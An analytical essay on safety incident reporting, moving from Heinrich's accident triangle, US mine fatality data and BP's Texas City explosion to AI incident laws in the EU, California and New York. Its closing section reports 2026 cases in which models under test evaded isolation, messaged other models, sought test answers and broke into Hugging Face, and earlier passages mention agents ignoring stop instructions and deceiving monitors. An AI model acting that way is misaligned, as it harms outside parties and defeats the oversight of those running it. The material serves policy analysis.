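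Suppose that over ten years a plant expects 290 minor injuries from falls and cuts and 10 from faulty pressure vessels. It also expects 0.2 deaths from falls and cuts and 1.8 from pressure vessels. If the plant halves its falls and cuts, minor injuries drop 48 percent, from 300 to 155, but expected deaths drop only 5 percent, from 2 to 1.9. A manager who looked only at the injury total would think the plant had become nearly twice as safe.

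The evidence for Heinrich's ratio is poor. Nobody can check it because the original data are not available. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives the totals as 1,666 major injuries, 48,334 minor injuries and 500,000 accidents without injury. Splitting 50,000 injuries in the ratio 1 to 29 gives almost exactly these injury totals, so someone may have calculated them from the ratio. Heinrich also counted an injury as major if it led to an insurance claim or a report to a state regulator, however slight it was, so the top of the triangle doesn't represent deaths. By 1959 Heinrich applied the ratio only to similar accidents, with similar causes, that happened to the same person.

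People who use the ratio often ignore that restriction. The sand-casting study found one explosion in Chinese foundries since 2001 and assumed that there had also been 29 accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none, although nobody had counted them.

Heinrich's earlier writing is more about causes than ratios. *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* describes an employee who removes the guard from a lathe, against instructions, and gets hurt. Insurers would code the accident under lathes and gears, which helps them set a premium but doesn't show an engineer that the guard was missing. Heinrich thought information about the severity of injuries was of little use in preventing them, and complained that engineers had no statistics on real causes.

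### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on reports that American mines must file with the federal government. They followed 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. For each type of event, they estimated how much one more event in a given year changed the odds of a death at the same mine the next year. An odds ratio of 1.10 means each additional event multiplied those odds by 1.10.

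| Event in the previous year | Number | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for hours worked and other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of event predicted deaths when considered separately. But a mine with 1,000 workers will have more injuries and deaths than a mine with ten, even if it is no more dangerous. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and the other types of event, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but disabling injuries and events without any injury still did.

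Events without injury were a better warning than most injuries, probably because of the threshold for reporting them. Mines have to report certain dangerous events, including fires, explosions and roof falls, even if nobody is hurt. About three quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. Yorio and Moore suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that these events had more in common with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries did.

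Even so, the warning was weak for any single mine. Judging by the mines' total years of operation, a death occurred in roughly one mine-year in 300. One extra event without injury would raise a mine's yearly chance of a death from about 0.33 percent to 0.34 percent, and ten would raise it to about 0.41 percent.

The study also doesn't support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury would match the effect of one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the figure should be about 25, or about 16 after allowing for hours worked and other events. A clearer triangle appeared when they grouped mines by total working days lost. After allowing for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none. However, they chose these groups after trying several others, which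 makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

Preventing small incidents also may not prevent deaths, even if the incidents predict them. A badly run mine may have both more roof falls and more deaths, and fixing one problem may leave the other. Yorio and Moore conclude that fewer small incidents should mean fewer deaths, but by "an unknown proportion". *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which used the same federal data, also found that less severe incidents could predict deaths the following year, with significant caveats. Of the earlier studies Yorio and Moore review, one found that minor and severe accidents had different causes, one on British railways found that they had similar causes, and one on health care found no fixed ratio between them.

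### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a disposal system whose stack opened into the air instead of leading to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which probably ignited when a nearby truck backfired. The explosion and fires killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180 others.

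The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that in July 2004 the refinery's managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. Three workers died at the refinery that year, but BP's rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Executives considered intervening but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

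But BP also had evidence of danger. The number of leaks, which the CSB describes as "tracked but not managed", rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion reported that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe, and some workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts.

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries, but did not ask it to determine the cause of the explosion. The Baker panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failing equipment. Precautions such as handrails and seat belts can lower injury rates without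 making a tower less likely to overflow. The panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

Other small events did share a cause with the disaster. The same stack had released flammable material eight times before. BP's databases omitted three of these releases and listed the other five as environmental releases. One section of the CSB's report says that two of the releases were investigated as safety incidents, but the summary says that none were. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had also risen above the gauge's range, and operators had not reported it. So Texas City is good evidence against relying on injury counts, but it also shows why small events can be worth recording.

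The injury data may have made things worse. The Baker panel thought it unsurprising that companies relied on injury rates, since the workplace safety regulator required them to keep those figures. The regulator also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which, according to the CSB, left less attention for rare catastrophes. This is a serious problem for the claim that collecting data can do no harm, because a mandatory count of the wrong events can reassure people who should be worried.

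BP was already counting leaks, so better measures need not be expensive. The Baker panel also recommended measures that don't depend on an accident, such as the number of overdue equipment inspections. Texas City had 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004 and 133 a year later. A CSB digest published for the disaster's 20th anniversary lists standards for process safety indicators among the changes that followed.

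Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. To judge how much eight releases should have worried BP, an investigator would need to know how many other refineries had eight releases and no explosion. Of the four BP refineries other than Texas City, Toledo recorded the most leaks in 2005. It had 99, more than five times as many as Carson, the next highest, but no comparable disaster that year. The Baker panel thought that even past process accidents were of limited use for predicting new ones, because they are rare and often have unrelated causes.

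### The rule of three

Sceptics can also point to the catastrophes that have not happened. Statisticians have a simple way to judge how reassuring such a record should be. If each use of a system has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster, and the uses are independent, the probability of *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule of three finds the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

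(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

When an event has not occurred in *n* cases, statisticians treat 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on its risk, because a higher risk would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. It works well when *n* is above 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. None has a cardiac arrest, but the risk could still be as high as 3 percent.

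Suppose people use an AI system a million times without a disaster. The upper bound on the disaster rate is then three per million uses, which would allow up to 3,000 disasters a day at a billion uses a day. A million successful tests are therefore weak evidence that a product used on that scale is safe.

After one day of actual use, with a billion uses and no disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate falls to three a day. After a year without a disaster, it falls to three a year. In general, after any period without a disaster, the upper bound is three disasters over the next period with the same amount of use. Lowering the bound to one disaster per century at a constant level of use would take 300 years without a disaster. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles for self-driving cars comes from the same calculation, applied to human drivers' rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100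 million miles.

The figure of 3,000 disasters a day is an upper bound, not a forecast. For a best estimate, Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5*n*), which gives 400 a day in the AI example. Neither number is evidence that any disaster will happen. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use the upper bound in later calculations to be cautious may get worse results. For example, a government that took 3,000 disasters a day as its estimate could ban technologies it should allow.

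The rule can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that someone would notice every disaster. If the capture rate were 14 percent, as in the American hospital study, the bound in the example would rise to about 21,000 a day. People might well overlook thousands of separate patients who received the wrong treatment, though nobody would overlook a single catastrophe that killed thousands.

Uses of the same model also may not be independent tests. A million uses for similar office tasks are closer to one test repeated many times than to a million different tests, so a fault that appears only when the model controls industrial equipment, or when an attacker finds a particular weakness, may never come up. The developer may also replace the model, and then some of the record no longer applies.

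### AI incidents with the same causes as severe ones

The mining and refinery records suggest asking what went wrong in an AI incident before asking how much harm it did. These are judgements about plausible causes, since nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to compare them with:

| Present incident | Severe event that might share its cause | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions or ignores an instruction to stop | An agent does the same while controlling important infrastructure | Operators may supervise infrastructure more closely |
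| A user gets round a model's safeguards to obtain forbidden advice | A user obtains real help with a weapon | Developers may have separate safeguards for weapons, and the model may lack the knowledge |
| A software fault causes one robotaxi to drag a pedestrian | The same fault causes accidents across a whole fleet | The fault may need unusual circumstances |

Several of the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories did little harm, but the same faults could have done much more. An agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone may set its owner back only an afternoon, but the incident resembles a mine roof fall with nobody underneath.

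Many common AI harms probably have little to do with catastrophe. A hiring program may reject good candidates because its training data were biased, note-taking software may invent a sentence in a patient's record, and a criminal may use a deepfake to steal money. These harms are worth preventing for their own sake, and small cases may be early signs of larger ones of the same kind. But if developers halved the number of invented sentences in medical records, that would be almost no evidence about whether an AI agent would obey an instruction to stop.

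Some cases are harder to classify, such as that of the student who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. The case may have exposed a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards. But a knife attack requires no rare knowledge, so the case doesn't show that the model could have helped with a biological weapon.

Two incidents can also have different technical faults but the same organisational cause. A company that released a faulty sepsis alert without adequate testing might be just as careless with a more dangerous product. The mining data are consistent with this, since badly run mines may have more accidents of several kinds. But Texas City had good personal safety figures and very poor process safety, so a company's record on one type of harm is an unreliable guide to its record on another.

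This affects what an incident report should contain. A law that requires reports only above a certain number of injuries or dollars of damage will exclude the AI equivalent of roof falls. A database that sorts incidents only by type and severity of harm will have the same weakness as the insurers' codes that Heinrich criticised. An engineer would need to know what the system could do, which safeguard failed and what prevented greater harm. Confidential near-miss reports can supply some of this information.

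### Two readings of the same record

Suppose two people agree that AI is either safe or dangerous, where dangerous means a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A worried person puts the chance that it is dangerous at 50 percent, and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent. After three years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule lowers these figures to 42 percent and 0.7 percent. After 30 years, they are about 4 percent and 0.04 percent. The clean record reduces both people's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't settle their disagreement.

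They may also disagree about whether the record is relevant. If the worried person expects a catastrophe only from much more capable systems, three quiet years with present ones should not change that person's mind. A sceptic who expects future systems to resemble present ones will find the same years reassuring. The worried person may see an agent's escape from a test environment as an early warning, while the sceptic sees a software fault that engineers found and fixed. Yorio and Moore could test whether roof falls predicted deaths because they had 668 fatal mine-years, but nobody can run that test for AI catastrophes.

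The two can still agree about parts of the problem. Suppose people give AI agents a billion tasks a day. In one task in 100,000 an agent attempts something forbidden, and monitors miss one attempt in 20. That leaves 500 missed attempts a day. Incident records could help to measure both rates. They could not show what share of missed attempts would lead to a catastrophe, so each person has to guess:

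| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attempts that cause a catastrophe | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Expected time between catastrophes | 55 years | 55,000 years |
| Expected time if monitors miss a tenth as many | 550 years | 550,000 years |

These figures are invented, but they show how small incidents can be useful even if nobody knows how often they lead to disaster. Better monitoring reduces both people's estimates by the same proportion. The sceptic would gain little protection from catastrophe, but may still want better monitoring because some of the 500 missed attempts would delete files or expose private data.

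The calculation assumes that a dangerous attempt is as easy to detect as an ordinary one. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be better at avoiding its monitors, so the miss rate for dangerous attempts could be higher than the rate measured on today's minor incidents.

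## Which events the EU, California and New York require to be reported

The first laws on AI incidents mostly require reports only after someone has been harmed, whereas American mines must report fires and roof falls even if no one is injured. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", while California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require them to report a "critical safety incident". The definitions of the two terms have little in common. For example, a hiring program that discriminates against women can be a serious incident in Europe but not a critical safety incident in California.

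### What each law covers

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
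- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Union's *Article 73* requires the company that developed the system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority, a product regulator, in the country where it occurred. The company must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within ten if someone died, and within two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread breach of EU law. The first report may be incomplete. The company must then investigate and correct the fault, and it must warn the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 78 sets a general confidentiality rule for authorities that handle companies' information, and Article 73 has no such rule of its own.

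Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models, those that carry "systemic risk" under the Act. These developers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The deadlines are similar, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the reporting template adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. Developers also send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

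SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, whose training takes an exceptional amount of computing power. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set its definition beside the European one. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
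- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A California Assembly committee's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority.

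An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used higher thresholds: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators amended the act in 2026, and the final version adopts California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report to the state.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest general-purpose models | California | New York |
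|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority or AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| In force in December 2026 | Not in practice | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2027 |

### Duties in force in December 2026

California has required reports since January 2026, but the public cannot read them because they are exempt from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Even these shared versions may omit details that companies regard as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services will start summarizing the incidents in 2027, so there is no official count yet. If the first summary lists no incidents, that could be due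 to the narrow definition or poor detection as much as to a lack of incidents.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act took effect as planned on August 2, 2026, but companies have almost nothing to report under it because the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, delayed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

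The reporting duty for the largest general-purpose models continues as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the Omnibus, companies that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models will report incidents involving most kinds of these systems to the AI Office instead of a national authority, once the high-risk rules apply.

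Some systems may never come under the high-risk rules. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (2026) that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have an incentive to release their riskiest systems early.

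A company could start selling a biased hiring program in 2026 and never have to send a report about it under Article 73, however many people the program rejected. This matters if data that nobody records at the time can't be recovered later.

### Indirect causes

AI often contributes to harm through a decision that a person makes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when a company must report such cases. An AI failure counts as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have happened in the way it did, or probably would not have. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, the software indirectly caused the harm. The fact that the doctor made the final decision doesn't exempt the company from reporting.

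Under the draft, a developer would have to report harm if its software failed during reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not if the harm resulted from misuse the developer could not have anticipated. It may be hard to tell the two apart, especially for a chatbot that people use in many ways.

Software that interprets medical scans is usually a medical device, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report incidents involving medical devices only when fundamental rights are infringed. Companies report physical injuries under the existing device rules instead. This avoids duplicate reports, a common complaint about the American cyber rule, but it also means the EU will have no single record of all serious harms from AI.

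The Act itself does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive information about incidents that need no action. One of its examples of indirect causation is a bank refusing someone a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly rated them as unreliable. A single refusal of this kind would probably not be reportable, but it would be if the system refused everyone from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission does not say how many people must be affected for the scale to count as large.

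The draft test for property damage is more exact, but it can count small losses and exclude large ones. The damage must make the property unusable for its purpose and should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. A ruined €300 bicycle could meet that test, while €4 million of damage to a €100 million power plant could not. The Commission also lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, so an authority would have some room to correct such results.

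The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### Five events under five definitions

The next table applies these laws, and the definitions that the AI Incident Database and the OECD use, to five events. It assumes that every law is fully in force and that the hiring tool is new enough for the AI Act to cover it. The entries are interpretations, and a regulator or court could disagree with some.

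| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest models | California and New York | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot | No, unless the chatbot is high-risk | Yes, if a link is reasonably likely | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
| A criminal uses a deepfake to steal $45,000 | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
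| A biased hiring tool rejects thousands of people | Yes | Possibly, if it runs on such a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone steals a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably only a hazard |
| A model in testing files real government forms | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Depends on the harm | Probably a hazard |

The definitions treat the suicide differently mainly because they set different standards for causation. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms, so a credible news report or lawsuit may be enough. In Europe, the developer of a large model has to consider whether the chatbot probably made a difference. In California and New York, the only category that might fit is a loss of control that causes death, but a chatbot that answers a user normally is hardly out of its developer's control, even if its answers are harmful.

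Reporting rules need some test of causation. If ten in every 100,000 people died by suicide each year, a chatbot with 100 million typical users would have about 10,000 such deaths among them each year even if it had no effect on anyone. If developers had to report every user's death, the cases where the chatbot encouraged the person would be hard to find among the rest. But a strict test would exclude some of those cases, because a developer can rarely show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

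For the $45,000 fraud, the main difference is severity. The loss may be the victim's life savings, and the public databases have no minimum loss, but California's threshold is $1 billion. Reaching it would take more than 22,000 frauds of this size, and the state would have to treat them all as one incident. In Europe, the program that made the deepfake is probably not high-risk, and the Commission's test for property damage fits physical damage better than lost money. None of these laws is likely to require a report of deepfake fraud, although it is among the harms that sceptics of catastrophic risk take most seriously.

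The hiring tool shows that definitions of harm differ. It has killed nobody and broken nothing, but the European law treats discrimination as a serious incident, and the Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. If the tool operated in at least three EU countries, the developer might have only two days to report, less than for a death. California's definition covers only injury and catastrophic danger. The AI Incident Database would include the tool if editors could identify specific events and not only a statistical pattern.

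California requires a report of stolen model weights only once the theft has resulted in death or injury, even though a thief who has a copy can remove the model's safeguards and use it for years. By then, investigators may be unable to tell which model the attacker used or where it came from. The EU's five-day reporting deadline is much more useful as a warning. The AI Incident Database would probably leave out the theft because the AI system did not cause it.

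In the last event, one of the 2026 laboratory incidents, a model did something in the outside world that its developer had not intended. Article 73 applies to systems on the market, so it would not normally cover a model still in testing. California's law does cover a developer's internal use, but a model filing a form would count only if it also deceived its developer to evade controls and materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state might learn of the problem that way, but the summaries are about risk in general and need not describe a particular event.

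Of the five events, this one is most like a roof fall with nobody underneath, and no law in the table clearly requires it to be reported.

### Harm or near miss

Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat potential harm as the first open problem in defining AI incidents. The European and OECD definitions of an incident require actual harm. California's clause on deception is a limited exception because it may require a developer to report before anyone is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some other industries systematically look for near misses, but AI has no widely adopted way to do this.

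The argument for including near misses is that they are much more common than incidents that cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim's review of nine industries, cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a rule limited to major harm would miss more than 99 percent of them.

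The other 9,900 reports would justify the work only if someone could learn enough from them. If each cost $2,000 to prepare and read, the wider rule would cost an extra $19.8 million a year. Valuing each death prevented at $10 million, the rule would about break even if it prevented two more deaths a year. The $2,000 figure is invented, and near misses would probably cost less to describe than deaths. The result also depends on which near misses the rule includes.

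Wei and Heim favour compulsory reporting of severe harm and voluntary reporting of less serious events. But their evidence shows that voluntary reporting can fail outside aviation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied NASA's confidential reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did not work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. If they are right, a law that makes reporting near misses voluntary may produce very few reports of them.

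### One event or many

It is also unclear where one incident ends and another begins. Suppose 40 employers in five EU countries use the same biased hiring tool, and it wrongly rejects 3,000 applicants. This could be one incident because there is one faulty tool, 40 because each employer used it separately, or 3,000 because each applicant was harmed separately. Article 73 requires the developer to report to the authority in every country where the incident occurred, so five authorities may each receive a report even if everyone agrees that it is one incident.

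The choice affects the burden of reporting and the usefulness of the data. An engineer would learn little more from three thousand reports about the same fault than from one good report, but a count of one would hide the scale of the harm. The simplest solution is one report per fault, with an estimate of the number of people affected. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a company may struggle to establish this number when it first reports, so it might have to add it later.

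Dates are also ambiguous. The European form has fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it, but does not define these terms. For the hiring tool, the "end" could be the day the developer corrected the software or the day the last rejected applicant received a fair decision, which might never happen. The two kinds of date would give very different figures for how long incidents last.

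### Severity and loopholes

A high severity threshold is the easiest way to limit the number of reports, and it suits a government that mainly wants to know about disasters. It works badly for harms that are small individually but large in total, such as deepfake fraud. It can also leave a company unsure whether it must report an event. If an attacker used a frontier model to try to kill hundreds of people but injured only three, a lawyer could argue either way about whether a catastrophic risk had materialised.

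Evidence from data breaches suggests that the exact wording of reporting requirements matters. Several American states require companies to tell the attorney general when someone steals customers' data. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari which found that these requirements reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches.

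This is some of the better evidence that a reporting duty can prevent harm even if officials do little with the reports. It is also a reason to worry about California's exemption for tests designed to provoke deception. The exemption is sensible, because developers should be free to look for bad behaviour without reporting every instance they find. But a developer that discovered real deception during a loosely defined test might be tempted to say that the test was designed to provoke it.

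Vague terms create a similar problem. When the American road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a fault was a defect or that it affected safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified. The AI laws use terms such as "serious", "large scale" and "materially increased", and a company that wants to avoid reporting can dispute each of them.

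### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim identify seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make. For each one, the table compares the European and Californian laws with H.R. 9333, a bill in Congress that would create a voluntary national programme.

| Choice | EU, Article 73 | California | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Early warning and accountability | Tracking and addressing severe events | Finding and managing flaws |
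| Who reports to whom | Developers, to national authorities or the AI Office | Frontier developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services | Volunteers, to a national database |
| Type of event | Safety and rights | Safety, and security breaches that injure someone | Safety and security |
| Stage of harm | Actual harm | Mostly actual harm | No harm necessary |
| Enforcement | Compulsory | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary |
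| Anonymity | Authorities know the developer | Officials know the developer, but the public cannot see the report | Not yet decided |
| After the report | Company investigates and authority takes measures | Officials may share it and will summarise incidents from 2027 | Government reports to Congress within three years |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems successfully combine learning from failures with holding companies accountable. The European Commission wants Article 73 to do both. It requires a developer to explain its failure to the authority that can take action against it, whereas American pilots report to NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

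The people who know about an incident are also often not the ones who must report it. A European survey that Wei and Heim cite found that 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and only 10 percent told a government agency. Automated monitoring does not make up for this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A law that relies on developers to report incidents will therefore work better if users can easily complain to them.

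California's law partly addresses this by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents directly. But a member of the public is unlikely to know that a model has deceived its developer, and the harms people can more easily observe, such as fraud or discrimination, mostly do not qualify.

California requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could fill in the form quickly without explaining which safeguard failed. The EU's duty to investigate takes more work but is more likely to produce that information.

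### Costs and the proposals in Congress

In June 2025, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They recommended adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. They also thought that existing regulators could address some of the risks the reports revealed without new powers over AI. This is a good argument that reporting has benefits, but it doesn't settle how broad the duty to report should be, and most of the burden depends on that.

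Wei and Heim say that they did not do a full cost-benefit analysis and that other policies might achieve the same goals better. Sidhu and colleagues expect that a broader reporting duty would increase the burden on companies and on the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if people have to review each one. They also describe the opposing view that only a broad duty would reveal harms that look insignificant individually.

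The dispute over the European delay shows how differently people judge the burden. The EU presented the extra time as a chance for companies and regulators to prepare. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares that companies could save compliance costs by rushing risky systems to market before the rules apply. Those savings would come from avoiding all the high-risk rules, including testing and documentation, so they don't show what incident reporting alone costs.

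One official estimate does concern AI incidents. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) examined a predecessor of H.R. 9333. It estimated that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, would need three employees at about $250,000 each per year, for a total of $3 million from 2025 to 2029. The estimate covers only the government's costs and leaves out companies' time, because the bill imposed no duty on them.

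If a life is valued at $10 million, the work would be worth that $3 million if it had about a one in three chance of preventing one death. But NIST's work under the 2024 bill was mostly to agree on definitions, update an existing database of software vulnerabilities and advise Congress on how voluntary incident reporting might work. Three employees could design a reporting system, but the $115.9 million annual budget for the American cyber rule suggests that running one could cost far more.

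Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), in June 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. Her revised version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026), would direct NIST to develop a national database of AI "flaws" or adapt an existing one. A university or research institution could run the database.

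A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or undesirable effects. It does not have to involve malice or harm. The model that filed real government forms would probably qualify if its developer had at least an implicit policy against such behaviour. The hiring tool might too. This is the broadest definition among the laws and bills compared here, and it is practical partly because reporting would be voluntary. But if AI companies respond as the railways did, the database could remain nearly empty.

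Under the revised bill, the collection of information on flaws would start while NIST studies whether to track incidents too. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and others to consider a voluntary system for tracking incidents, and would assess whether it would be useful and cost-effective. It would have three years to report back to Congress.

Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act takes the opposite approach and would require a few developers to report incidents. They would have to report the theft of model weights even if it had not injured anyone. According to PYMNTS, they would also have to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight, and the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. The bill would cover more of the warning signs that worry people about advanced AI than California's law does, but it would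 do little to record deepfake fraud or biased hiring.

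## The 2026 incidents at AI laboratories

A few weeks after Moran introduced that bill, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Other developers then searched the records of their own tests and found similar events. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of models taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. About half of the cases affected someone outside the company developing the model.

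### OpenAI's security evaluation

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around both restrictions. They left messages for models working on other tasks, reached the internet, and looked for answers to their test questions on other companies' systems. From July 10 they spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, where they obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

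Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw a model using the improvised message system and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 4 the models' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were.

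These were near misses, and OpenAI had some record of them before anyone outside was affected. The information would have helped only if it had reached someone who understood it and could stop the tests.

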